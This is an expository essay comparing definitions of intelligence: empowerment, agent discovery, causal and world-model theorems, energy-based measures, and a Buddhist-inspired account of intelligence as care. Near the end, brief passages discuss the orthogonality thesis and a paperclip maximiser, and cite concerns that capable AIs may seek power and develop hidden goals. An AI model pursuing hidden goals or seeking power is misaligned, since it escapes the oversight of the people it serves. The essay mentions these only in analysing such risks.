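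Empowerment therefore measures the control *available* to an agent, which depends on its body, its sensors and its surroundings. Money in the bank is a standard example of empowerment, so the man who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates becomes more empowered but no more intelligent. People also train machines to seek empowerment, but Salge and colleagues warn that such a machine won't seek out a goal in a place with few options, such as a charger at the end of a dead-end corridor.

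### If actions had different effects

We can test whether an agent uses its control for a purpose by changing what its actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%.

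If the mouse can tell which side it ended up on, its empowerment is about 0.19 bits, wherever the cheese is. But if we usually put the cheese on the left, a hungry mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. If we instead leave the cheese on the right but change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it should also learn to head left, since that is now the best way to end up on the right.

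Kenton and colleagues use further experiments of this kind to work out what the mouse wants. If we arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat passes both experiments for control, but by this definition it isn't an agent either, because it can correct for changes in the room's temperature but not for a change in what its own action does. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will switch the device on when the room is cold and keep it on as the room gets colder.

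Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat *together with its designers* is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, they say that a trained policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They think this shows that simple agents get much of their direction from whatever created them. It also means that whether we find an agent depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, which is another example of Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on the observer's choices.

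The experimenter also has the harder tasks of deciding which variables to include and making sure that the system can find out about each change, since even a person won't adapt to a change they don't know about. The guarantee that the method finds all the agents and only the agents assumes, among other things, that each agent always chooses the best available behaviour, which real mice and people don't do.

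### What success under many changes requires

The mouse has to cope with two kinds of change. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent able to cope with a great many kinds must have learned a causal model of its environment. They assumed nothing about how the agent works inside.

Richens and Everitt consider tasks in which an agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. Other variables influence the score and one another through a network of causes. An experimenter can intervene on any of these variables, or intervene at random with some chosen probability, and tells the agent what the intervention is. The agent can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one. The main premise is that the agent's regret stays low under every such intervention. They also assume that the best decision depends on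 how the environment behaves, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the barometer example, a forecaster sees only the needle and gets a point for correctly saying "storm" or "no storm". An experimenter pushes the needle to low every morning, so it no longer carries any information. Because storms still come on 30% of days, the forecaster should say "no storm".

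Suppose the experimenter can also create storms, and does so on a random fraction r of days. The forecaster knows r but not which days. The total chance of a storm is r + (1 − r) × 0.3, which reaches one half when r is 2/7, or about 29%. A perfect forecaster will switch to predicting a storm at that point. Someone who didn't know that the natural chance of a storm was 0.3 could calculate it from the value of r at which the forecaster switched.

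The experimenter then repeats this with the needle pushed to high. If the forecaster again switches at 2/7, the chance of a storm is the same whichever way the experimenter pushes the needle, so the needle doesn't cause storms. A forecaster who wrongly thought it did might say "storm" every time the experimenter pushed it to low. With no artificial storms, that forecaster would be right on 30% of days, whereas saying "no storm" would have been right on 70%.

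With enough experiments of this sort, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the causes of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If the agent is slightly less than perfect, the reconstruction contains errors that grow in proportion to the agent's regret, as long as the regret is small, and it may miss some weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these interventions.

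Their more realistic example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions and seeing who gets better. To judge accurately which patients are at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

This result strongly supports including "causal" in a definition of intelligence. If intelligence means succeeding across many environments, as it does for Legg and Hutter, then it requires causal knowledge. They did not write that requirement into their definition, so the result also counts as explanatory use.

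Richens and Everitt's theorems give weaker support for including "control" in the definition. They cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that its score depends on. That includes forecasting but excludes the work of a thermostat, which changes the temperature it is meant to regulate. Richens and Everitt expect the proofs to extend to tasks in which actions have consequences, but so far they have shown only that good *judgement* under changing conditions requires causal knowledge, and someone who only gave advice could have all of that knowledge.

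The premise is also demanding, since it requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, and no doctor could meet that standard. Richens and Everitt think, plausibly, that an agent that copes with fewer changes will have learned a less complete model.

### New goals in the same world

A second theorem does cover agents whose actions change the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can see the complete state of its environment and receives a different goal each time. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

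A *world model* here is an estimate of the chance that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains that people use the term for many other things.) Richens and colleagues show that we can recover such a model from the agent's choices alone. If P is one of these chances, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then the error in the recovered estimate of P is at most

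√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can manage goals with 101 subgoals, and at most 0.05 with 401. So an agent that does this well on long tasks must have learned quite accurately how the world works, even if it often fails.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose we ask a robot to pull an unreliable lever 100 times, with the goal that the lever works either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. The robot must commit to one option with its first move. If it chooses "more than 40", that is probably the easier option. We can then raise the number until the robot switches to the other option. If it switches at around 60, the lever probably works about 60% of the time.

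An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from the agent's choices, even if it always made the best choice. This result explains the thermostat better than the good regulator slogan did. A thermostat responds to the current temperature and never has to plan, so we have no reason to think it contains a model of the room.

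They also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This was a toy environment, but the experiment suggests the theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on agents being reliable at every goal.

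Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have a world model. They present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. But they prove only that the information in a world model is present in the agent's behaviour, and they say the agent might not use it to plan. Brooks could accept that and still deny that the agent contains any explicit representation. The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to change.

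Pursuing new goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose two things always change together after an agent acts, and one causes the other. The agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly without knowing which is the cause. But if somebody intervenes directly on one of them, the agent needs to know which is the cause to predict what happens to the other. So a system could control a familiar environment very well with an incomplete understanding of its causal structure.

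### A wildfire and a bomb

Two proposals from 2026 include energy in the definition. A wildfire and a bomb are good tests for them because both have enormous effects, but nobody thinks either is intelligent.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Processing is irreversible if it merges states that were previously distinct, as when a computer erases part of its memory, and physics sets a minimum on the energy this must release as heat. Fagan measures information in nats, each about 1.44 bits. To measure the work, he compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had stayed passive. This is a sensible use of the idea of intervention, since it doesn't credit a bystander who watches a dam burst with the work done by the water.

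A bomb gets credit for the energy it releases, because the TNT would not have exploded without the detonator. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, so if the detonator irreversibly processes a single bit, or 0.69 nats, the bomb scores about 6 million joules per nat. A mathematician processes far more information and does very little physical work, and so scores much lower.

Fagan can avoid this result by counting only the work that serves a goal, but the goal has to come from outside the system. The bomb scores zero if the goal is to prove a theorem and extremely well if the goal is to demolish a building. (His final formula uses all the work the system causes, although he describes it as goal-directed.) The score also depends on what we count as the system's information. If we include the explosive in the system and count the disorder among its molecules, the bomb scores far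 lower.

The wildfire has the same problems. Without the fire, the forest would still be standing, so the fire causes a great deal of change. Burning is highly irreversible, so the fire has a score, but that score depends on which differences between its states we count. A farmer who wanted to clear the land could say that the fire did useful work. The proposal seems better as a measure of efficiency, once we have settled on an agent and a goal, than as a test of whether something is intelligent.

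The other proposal defines intelligence as adaptive control of energy. A system is intelligent to the extent that it uses information and feedback to direct energy towards its goals as conditions change, preferably without using up its future options. The wildfire isn't intelligent by this definition because it burns whatever is next to it. If we clear a strip of forest in its path, it does nothing to get around the gap. It also destroys the fuel it needs to continue. The bomb isn't intelligent either, because it explodes the same way whatever is nearby. A guided missile is intelligent to a small extent, since it corrects its course.

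The definition classifies these cases correctly, but it has no formula, and two people could easily disagree about how adaptive a plant or a company is. It is also unclear what energy adds to it. Everything physical uses energy, and the wildfire and the bomb fail to meet the definition because they lack feedback, not because they handle energy badly. A chess player uses about as much energy on a blunder as on a brilliant move.

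## Intelligence as care

A thermostat acts on the gap between its setting and the room's temperature. Doctor and colleagues base their account of intelligence on such gaps. The control view concerns how well a system closes them, but Doctor and colleagues are more interested in which gaps a system can notice and respond to.

### Stress, care and intelligence

They call such a gap *stress* and define it as the difference between the current state and the optimal state. A thermostat set to 20° in an 18° room has a stress of two degrees. They also count conflicts between the parts of a system as stress. Suppose a house has one furnace and two thermostats, set to 18° and 22°. Their total stress is at least four degrees at any temperature. At 20° each is two degrees off, and at 18° one is at its setting while the other is four degrees off.

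The word "optimal" can mislead. Doctor and colleagues also write of "desired" and "life-optimal" states, which can differ. A smoker who lights a cigarette gets closer to the state he desires but further from the one that would keep him healthy. For the definition to cover bacteria and thermostats, the optimal state has to be whatever state the system is organised to reach, even if it is bad for everyone. A thermostat set to 35° therefore counts as under stress in a comfortable room, because the room is colder than its setting.

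*Care* is concern for the relief of stress. It requires only that a system spends energy on relieving stress, not that it feels affection, so a bacterium that swims towards sugar cares about sugar. *Intelligence* is then "the degree of capacity for identifying and seeking such relief".

So far this nearly restates the goal view. Doctor and colleagues compare stress to the numbers that drive machine learning, such as a loss, which measures how far a program's answers are from the right ones. We could also describe Legg and Hutter's reward-collecting agent as relieving its stress.

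But the definition includes a motive, which a definition in terms of ability leaves out. A system could contain a perfect map of the world and do nothing with it. Stress explains why a system acts at all. The definition also requires only seeking relief, not achieving it. A doctor who notices all the illness in a town and works hard to treat it is good at identifying and seeking relief, even if most of the patients stay ill.

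A sequel, *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), joins the three terms in a feedback loop. ("Autopoietic" means self-producing.) An agent now responds to a *perceived* mismatch between what is and what should be. This is an improvement, because an agent can't respond to a mismatch it doesn't notice. The sequel also treats the mismatch as evidence of a link between ethics and the nature of things. That seems hasty, because what "should be" for the thermostat set to 35° is only the temperature somebody chose.

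### The cognitive light cone

Doctor and colleagues compare systems by the size of the largest goal each can pursue. They plot this size on a diagram with axes for space and time, and call the resulting shape a *cognitive light cone*. The name comes from relativity, where a light cone marks out the events that light from a given event could reach. The cognitive version is widest at the present and narrows toward the past and the future, because memory fades and predictions become less reliable.

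A bacterium has a tiny cone. It can manage the sugar concentration around it, with a little memory and a little prediction. A dog has a much larger cone, but Doctor and colleagues think it probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months' time. A human's cone can extend beyond their own death. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, also use sugar to make the comparison, noting that a person can buy it for a cake, store it, and even work to stabilise the world's food prices over the coming century.

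The cone's boundary marks how far a creature's goals extend in space and time, not how far it can sense or act. Someone can see a star without having any goals that involve it. Because the cone measures goals, we can use it to compare creatures that can't take the same test, such as an octopus and a dog. The resulting ranking also fits the clear cases, with an adult human above a dog, a dog above a bacterium, and a rock unranked.

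The cone works less well for close comparisons. Pezzulo and Levin say that it really has many more than two dimensions, including the complexity of an agent's goals, the variety of ways it can reach them, and a "radius of care" that includes other beings. An agent can be strong in some of these and weak in others. A honey bee finds its way over a large area but may not look far ahead in time. If another animal remembers and plans over longer periods but never leaves its pond, we can't tell from the diagram which of the two is more intelligent. Doctor and colleagues accept that their definition is partly "in the eye of the beholder", because an observer has to choose which problems to look at.

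### What an agent cares about and what it can reach

A goal can be out of reach, so Doctor and colleagues distinguish two cones. The *care light cone* is the region of space and time containing the states an agent can care about. The *physical light cone* contains the states the agent could reach from its current state. They illustrate the difference with a diagram of chess, in which each point is a position on the board.

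| | Physically reachable | Physically unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the care cone | A checkmate the player can see and play for | A checkmate that needs rooks and a queen the player has lost |
| Outside the care cone | A position too many moves ahead for the player to foresee | A position the rules forbid and the player never considers |

The example uses "care" in two senses. In the first, the care cone contains positions the player wants, such as checkmates. But Doctor and colleagues then say a perfect player's care cone would cover every possible board, because that player sees every possibility. A perfect player still doesn't want to lose, so the larger cone must contain the positions a player can take into account. Its size depends on how far ahead the player can calculate. In this second sense, a wide care cone is a kind of skill, and a beginner can't acquire it by deciding to.

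### The Bodhisattva's vow

The Buddhist part of the account starts with *duḥkha*, a Sanskrit word often translated as "suffering". Doctor and colleagues think "stress" is a good translation, since the word describes a world of restless, craving beings whose dissatisfaction drives them to act. In their terms, every living thing is always some distance from its optimal state, and that distance keeps it active.

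The next idea is *no-self*. Buddhists generally deny that there is a single, lasting individual inside a person. On this view, what we call a self is a changing process, and our impression of something more permanent is an illusion. Doctor and colleagues add that an agent models itself with the same machinery it uses to model others. (They also argue that no self controls its own thoughts.)

On the light cone model, a self is as large as its goals, so it can grow. A control loop that measures an agent's own state can also measure someone else's if the agent has sensors that face outwards. If a thermostat has a second sensor in the flat next door and its furnace is connected to both homes, it may have two degrees of stress from its own room and five from the neighbour's, and it can reduce both in the same way.

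If there is no lasting self, nobody has a special reason to put themselves first. That alone doesn't give anyone a reason to help others, since they could equally conclude that nobody matters. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that Buddhist philosophers still debate how genuine care is possible in a world without real individuals. But the tradition they describe teaches that a *Bodhisattva* is driven by affectionate care for living beings as well as by insight into how things are, and that each supports the other.

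People set out on the Bodhisattva's path by vowing to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. Awakening here includes omniscience, which the Bodhisattva seeks in order to help these beings. Omniscience means knowing everything both as it is and as it seems to those who perceive it.

An astronomer planning space travel for people many generations from now has vast but limited concerns. Doctor and colleagues argue that if she takes the vow, its content alone makes her care light cone infinite. It then covers every being in all of space and time, including the past, since changing things skilfully requires knowing how they came about. Because they hold that what an agent can care about is a central determinant of its intelligence, they conclude that infinite care leads directly to "open-ended, and thus infinite, intelligence".

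They don't claim that the ceremony makes the astronomer cleverer. Her physical light cone doesn't change, so they draw the new Bodhisattva as a finite physical cone inside an infinite sphere of care.

But they also write that goals cease to exist if the care cone extends over every possible state. Perhaps they mean an agent's private goals, which would fit the idea of no-self. A definition that starts from goals still needs to explain what the Bodhisattva is then trying to achieve.

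Doctor and colleagues also give a more practical argument for the vow. Wider concerns bring harder problems, which require more intelligence, which reveals more problems. On this account the work never ends, though people often hope that greater intelligence will reduce their stress. Someone who has gladly accepted an endless task is less likely to be disappointed and give up.

Pezzulo and Levin describe the same kind of growth in cooking. A cook who starts with milk, flour and heat can make only a few simple things, such as flat dough. But the dough can become bread, and the bread can become crumbs for another dish, so each success gives the cook more to try. The example makes it plausible that the supply of problems is endless, but cooks can discover this without taking a vow.

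### Three other ambitions

To show what is special about the vow, Doctor and colleagues compare it with three ambitions that are just as sweeping.

Doctor and colleagues think that someone who vowed to know everything throughout time and space would have a less impressive cone than the Bodhisattva. Care drives an agent both to measure the world and to modify it, whereas the pursuit of knowledge includes no explicit drive to modify anything. They think the pursuit of knowledge may therefore become passive in a self-defeating way, and they suggest that superintelligence may require care.

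But a person who watched and never intervened would find it hard to tell causes from correlations. Someone serious about seeking knowledge would therefore run experiments, build laboratories and probably invent a lot of technology.

The seeker lacks a reason to use the results. She might find the cure for a disease and move on to the next question while people kept dying of it. That is a good reason to prefer a Bodhisattva for running a hospital, but it doesn't seem to make the seeker less intelligent. She also has plenty of stress as Doctor and colleagues define it, because there is an enormous gap between what she knows and everything there is to know.

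The second rival vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for personal pleasure, a vow that covers the same beings as the Bodhisattva's. Doctor and colleagues reply that personal needs are limited and rather predictable, because people who want everything for themselves mostly want pleasure, wealth and health. A Bodhisattva has a far more varied task, because they must discover what each of infinitely many different beings needs.

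They are right that the subjugator can save trouble by treating everyone alike. A jailer can give a thousand prisoners the same cell and meals, while a doctor has to fit the drug to the patient. But a simple aim may need complicated means. Checkmate takes one sentence to explain, but learning to force it on a good opponent takes years. The jailer may also have more to find out about each person, because prisoners hide their plans to escape, while patients usually tell the doctor where it hurts.

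Doctor and colleagues have also changed the measure. Both vows extend over all of space and time, so their goals are equal in scale. The Bodhisattva ranks higher only if we count how varied the goals are, and the original diagram has no axis for that.

The third rival is Māra, who in Buddhist scripture is sometimes an evil deity who tried to distract Siddhartha on the eve of his awakening, and sometimes a general principle of evil and deception. Doctor and colleagues imagine him reversing the Bodhisattva's vow and promising to prevent the awakening of beings wherever they are. This is their hardest case, because Māra wants nothing for himself and attends to everyone. They admit that his cone seems to surpass those of merely selfish agents. They answer that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which "entails far less measurement and modification" than endless transformation.

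That isn't always true. A thermostat that holds a room at 20° all winter has to keep measuring and acting because the weather keeps changing. Doctor and colleagues themselves describe life as an effort to reach a setpoint despite a disruptive environment.

Pezzulo and Levin give examples from biology. When planarian flatworms are exposed to barium, their heads quickly break down, but they then grow new heads that work with the barium still present. They do this by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands, although their species had no history of dealing with barium. Newts normally build a kidney tubule from 8 to 10 cells, but if researchers make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the same opening. In both cases the goal is to keep the usual body, but reaching it takes a new solution.

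Preventing an outcome can also leave less room for failure than bringing it about. Suppose 1,000 beings each get one chance to awaken, and Māra blocks each attempt with 99% reliability. His chance of stopping all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose a Bodhisattva has only a 1% chance each year of awakening each being who remains. After 1,000 years, the chance that everyone has awakened is about 96%. The Bodhisattva can try again after a failure, but if awakening is permanent, Māra cannot reverse one.

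Whether Māra or the Bodhisattva has the easier task depends on what would happen if neither did anything. If ten beings each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of awakening unaided, the chance that none awakens is 99%. Māra therefore needs only about 0.01 bits of optimization to ensure that none does, while the Bodhisattva needs about 100 bits to awaken all ten. If each being has a 999 in 1,000 chance instead, the two figures swap.

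Doctor and colleagues assume something like the first case, in which beings will go on suffering unless somebody helps. They liken Māra to entropy and inertia, which resist every effort to improve things. Their conclusion is correct in such a world, because Māra has almost nothing to do, but not once the world also contains a skilled Bodhisattva, since Māra then has to notice and counter everything she does.

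### Scope and skill

All three comparisons concern what an agent is trying to do, not how well it does it. Suppose two machines water a garden with ten beds. Each bed starts with 100 units of stress, a measure of how far its soil is from the ideal moisture. One machine tracks a single bed and removes 95% of its stress, while the other tracks all ten and removes 10% from each.

| | Narrow machine | Wide machine |
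|---|---|---|
| Beds it tracks | 1 | 10 |
| Stress it can notice | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stress it removes | 95 | 100 |
| Share of that stress it removes | 95% | 10% |

The wide machine is more intelligent if we measure scope, since it responds to ten times as many variables, but the narrow machine is far ahead on skill. If we add up the stress each one removes, the wide machine leads by 100 to 95, but it would lose by 90 to 95 if it removed 9% from each bed instead of 10%. The number of variables also depends partly on how we describe the garden. If the ten beds always dry out together, we could say that the wide machine tracks one variable, the garden's average moisture.

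Doctor and colleagues do address skill. They expect an intelligent system to find a simpler solution to a problem than an unintelligent one would, for example by using fewer resources. A computer can estimate π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle, or by using a more elaborate method that multiplies very large numbers efficiently. The two methods use different amounts of memory and computing power. But they give no rule for weighing a simpler solution against a wider scope.

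Scope still belongs in their definition, because if intelligence were only the share of stress that an agent removed, an agent could improve its score by ceasing to care. The wide machine could switch off nine of its sensors and immediately cut its stress by 90%, from 1,000 units to 100, while the plants went on drying out. Counting scope makes this a loss. Including scope also fits how we judge people. We would hesitate to call a man highly intelligent if he organised his breakfast perfectly but couldn't think about anything else.

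Legg and Hutter's formula also rewards breadth, but it includes a rule for combining breadth with skill. If we treat each bed as an environment with a weight of one tenth, and reward as the share of stress removed, the narrow machine scores 0.095 and the wide one 0.1. That near tie isn't very satisfying either. But every agent faces the same list of environments, so no agent can raise its score just by wanting more, whereas in Doctor and colleagues' account the agent's own concerns determine the list.

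*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) avoids this problem because each level of its scale of goal complexity depends on what an agent is able to do, so an agent can't move up by announcing a grander goal. The scale runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. To reach the intermediate level, for example, an agent must be able to break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them.

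### Whether a vow can raise intelligence

Suppose a child vows to end all disease. Her care light cone now seems to include every patient who will ever live, while an experienced cancer specialist may care only about the patients in one hospital. If the size of the cone measured intelligence, the child would be far more intelligent than the specialist.

Doctor and colleagues can reply that the child's physical light cone is still small. The vow has changed what she is committed to, and they never said that it changed what she can do. This reply is fair, but by making it they would concede that the care cone alone doesn't measure an agent's present intelligence.

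They can also reply that the vow is only the first step on a long path, on which a Bodhisattva develops insight and ability. A child who means what she says may study medicine and notice things that an indifferent classmate misses. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing what people learn after they broaden their concerns with what similar people learn if they don't. Doctor and colleagues argue from concepts and report no experiment of this kind.

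Parts of the paper support the more modest claim. Early on, it defines what an agent cares about as whatever the agent actively spends energy on despite disturbances. By that definition, a vow enlarges the child's cone only if it changes how she spends her energy, and then only by a finite amount, because her energy is finite. The chess example is even stricter, since a player's cone contains only the positions the player can foresee. The vow produces an infinite cone only if an agent counts as caring about everything its commitments cover, in which case anyone can have an infinite cone by saying a single sentence.

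In *Engineering Compassion*, the systems designer Sullberg reads the vow more practically. Sullberg takes "all sentient beings" to mean that no class of beings should be excluded in advance. A finite mind can follow that rule because it doesn't require calculations about infinitely many beings. But Sullberg treats the ability to recognise who is suffering, and what they need, as a separate requirement. The astronomer could sincerely exclude nobody and still fail to notice that her neighbour was ill.

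A finite life may even help. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) uses "care" in a different sense, to mean activity that comes from an agent's own drives and supports the wellbeing and survival of itself and others. It argues that things matter to an agent partly because its time will run out, which gives it a reason to act now rather than later. An agent with infinite concerns and unlimited time would have little reason to help anyone today. So a Bodhisattva's limited physical cone may force her to decide whom to help first.

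### Wide concerns and final goals

Even if wider care favours greater intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) gives a reason to doubt that very intelligent agents will be kind. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A familiar example, which Sullberg also uses, is a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips and which fills the world with them.

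Whether this contradicts Doctor and colleagues depends on what "favours" means. They may mean that wide concerns count as intelligence by definition. In that case, an agent with tiny concerns can't be highly intelligent, however well it plans, and the thesis is false for goals of that size. But the definition doesn't show what such an agent could do, and nothing seems to rule out a brilliant planner that cares only about one bed of tomatoes.

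They may instead mean that wide concerns tend to make agents more skilful. In that case they and Bostrom could both be right, because his thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is.

Their account also allows for intelligent malice. A machine that plans to turn every galaxy into paperclips has goals on the same scale as the Bodhisattva's. They define care as concern for the relief of stress, without specifying whose. Māra's stress rises whenever a being awakens, so in their sense he cares a great deal about keeping everyone else miserable. They can rank him below the Bodhisattva only by claiming that preventing change is easier than promoting it, but whether it is easier depends on the circumstances.

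Sullberg thinks that capability and care developed together wherever intelligence arose, until large language models gained capability without care. If that is right about language models, it supports Bostrom by showing that one can exist without the other. The claim about earlier history is doubtful, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion although its goals were limited to the chessboard. Sullberg adds that an intelligence with a hard boundary around a small self wouldn't be superintelligent "in any deep sense". That may be true, but such an intelligence might still plan better than everyone else.

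Some later researchers have taken up the idea of care without making it part of a definition of intelligence. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, cite Doctor and colleagues for "boundless care", one of four Buddhist principles they want to build into AI systems to make them safe. They report that prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to reflect on these principles improved its results on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond. This is some evidence that such prompts make a model behave better, but a safety benchmark can't show that care makes it more intelligent. Laukkonen and colleagues also worry that highly capable AIs will seek power and develop hidden goals, which would be much less likely if greater intelligence reliably brought wider and kinder concerns.

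## Intelligence as spontaneous activity

Care explains why an agent acts, but not whether its goals have to exist before it starts. Doctor and colleagues object to the phrase "predefined goals" because they think intelligence involves some spontaneity. *Spontaneity* here means activity that arises from a system and its situation rather than from a goal fixed beforehand. For example, someone might hum while washing up without having decided to hum.

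Doctor and colleagues don't define spontaneity, but they say it emerges from the "co-constitution of object, agent, and action", an idea from Buddhist philosophy.

### No separate controller

Doctor and colleagues hold that the agent, the action and the object aren't identical but can't be separated. A woman is a potter only because she shapes clay, and shaping needs both someone to do it and something to shape. We normally think of a potter as someone who exists first, then decides to make a pot, then shapes the clay. Doctor and colleagues reject this picture because it treats the agent as separate from the action she directs.

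The analysis goes back to Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist monk who probably lived in southern India between 150 and 250 CE. His central idea is *emptiness*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nāgārjuna* explains, a thing is empty if it doesn't exist independently of everything else. Nāgārjuna argued that causes and effects are both empty. An effect depends on its cause for its existence. A cause depends on its effect in a weaker way, since we wouldn't call it a cause if nothing followed from it. He concluded that we are wrong to think of causes and effects as independent things, not that causation is impossible.

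In his main work, *The Fundamental Wisdom of the Middle Way*, Nāgārjuna treats doers and deeds similarly. If a doer and a deed were the same thing, the potter would be her pot. If they were entirely separate, there could be a doer who had never done anything, just as a fire entirely separate from its fuel could burn forever without it. So each depends on the other. His school explicitly rejected the view that nothing exists, though some readers have taken this argument to mean that.

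The argument works against a controller that exists independently of everything else, but not against a goal that exists before the act. The woman depends on the pot only to be described as "its maker", and she may have decided last week how tall it should be. A thermostat also depends on its room, but somebody set it to 20° in advance.

Nāgārjuna also thought that everything was empty, including a rock rolling down a hill, so emptiness alone can't distinguish intelligent activity from any other kind. Doctor and colleagues could reply that they are describing an agent who has realised that things are empty, which takes more than accepting an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after measuring them has convinced us that they are equal. Similarly, someone can accept that she has no permanent self and still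 feel that she has one.

According to Doctor and colleagues, a Bodhisattva who has this deeper insight cares about everyone as naturally as most people care about themselves. So "spontaneous" has the fairly clear meaning that she helps without first having to talk herself into it. This is a psychological claim, but they support it with Buddhist tradition rather than experiments.

### Controlling the next thought

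Doctor and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on Nāgārjuna. They say that to have perfect control over her next thought, a woman would have to know exactly what she was going to think, and then think it. But if she knows that her next thought will be "the kettle is boiling", she has already thought it, and would only be thinking it again.

If she didn't control the earlier thought, her control began with something uncontrolled. If she did, she must have known that thought in advance too, and so on for ever. Doctor and colleagues find it absurd that she would think everything twice or need an endless line of prior controllers, and they conclude that the idea of controlling one's own mind is incoherent.

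The argument assumes that control requires knowing the exact result in advance, but feedback control doesn't. A thermostat controls the temperature without predicting when the furnace will next come on.

Thinking can work in much the same way. A man multiplying 17 by 6 doesn't know that he is about to think "102", or he wouldn't need to do the sum. But he controls what he is thinking about, because when he catches himself thinking about lunch, he goes back to the numbers. He only has to recognise whether a thought is about the sum, which he can do without knowing in advance what the thought will be.

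Doctor and colleagues could answer that this isn't *perfect* control, since the thought of lunch had to occur to him before he could dismiss it. That is true, but a thermostat also corrects errors only after they occur. If perfect control means specifying every act in advance, the argument rules out a kind of control that the control view does not require.

The endless line of controllers is a better argument. Somebody chose the thermostat's setting, and something led that person to choose 20°. If every choice required an earlier choice, nobody could start choosing. So the chain has to end in something the person didn't choose, perhaps an idea that just came to mind. This seems to show that even a very deliberate thinker relies on activity she doesn't control. It doesn't show that she has no predefined goals, because the chain could equally end in an inherited liking for warmth.

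Doctor and colleagues also concede that control of the mind may be coherent over a very long time, because someone can take up practices that gradually change the kinds of thoughts she tends to have. Suppose a meditator's mind wanders in 40 of every 100 thoughts, and after a year of practice it wanders in 20. She has deliberately lowered the proportion without choosing any individual thought. Doctor and colleagues even describe the Bodhisattva's vow as "a method for control".

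Once we accept this, control doesn't seem to require years. The man doing the sum changes the odds of what he thinks next within a second, by looking back at the page. The thermostat also controls something statistical, since temperature depends on the average motion of a huge number of molecules, none of which it steers individually.

### Skill, impulse and pleasure

Other writers have reached similar ideas without any argument about the self. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, describes a cook who carves oxen so skillfully that he has used the same knife for nineteen years. He slides the blade through the gaps between the joints, whereas an ordinary cook hacks at the bones and needs a new knife every month. He says that he no longer looks with his eyes but lets his spirit move as it likes, following the natural structure of the animal. Daoists call acting this way *wu wei*, often translated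 as "effortless action".

The story illustrates well how agent, act and object depend on one another, because each cut depends on the ox's joints as much as on the cook, who doesn't work from a detailed plan. But he had the goal of carving the ox before he picked up the knife, so only his movements are spontaneous. When he comes to a difficult joint, he slows down and watches closely, as anyone trying to avoid a mistake would. It also took him years of practice to move spontaneously.

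The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone looked for spontaneity earlier in the process. In *The Nature of Intelligence* (1924), he starts by assuming that conduct originates in the organism and that a stimulus only modifies it. On this view, when a hungry man crosses the road after smelling bread, his hunger was already pushing him to do something, and the smell directed him toward the bread.

Thurstone thought that an impulse starts out vague and becomes more specific as it turns into an action. He defined intelligence as the capacity to become conscious of the impulse while it is still vague and could lead to many different actions. A man who notices his anger only as he raises his fist can only choose whether to hit someone. If he notices it earlier, when it is just "I want this to stop", he can also leave, complain or make a joke.

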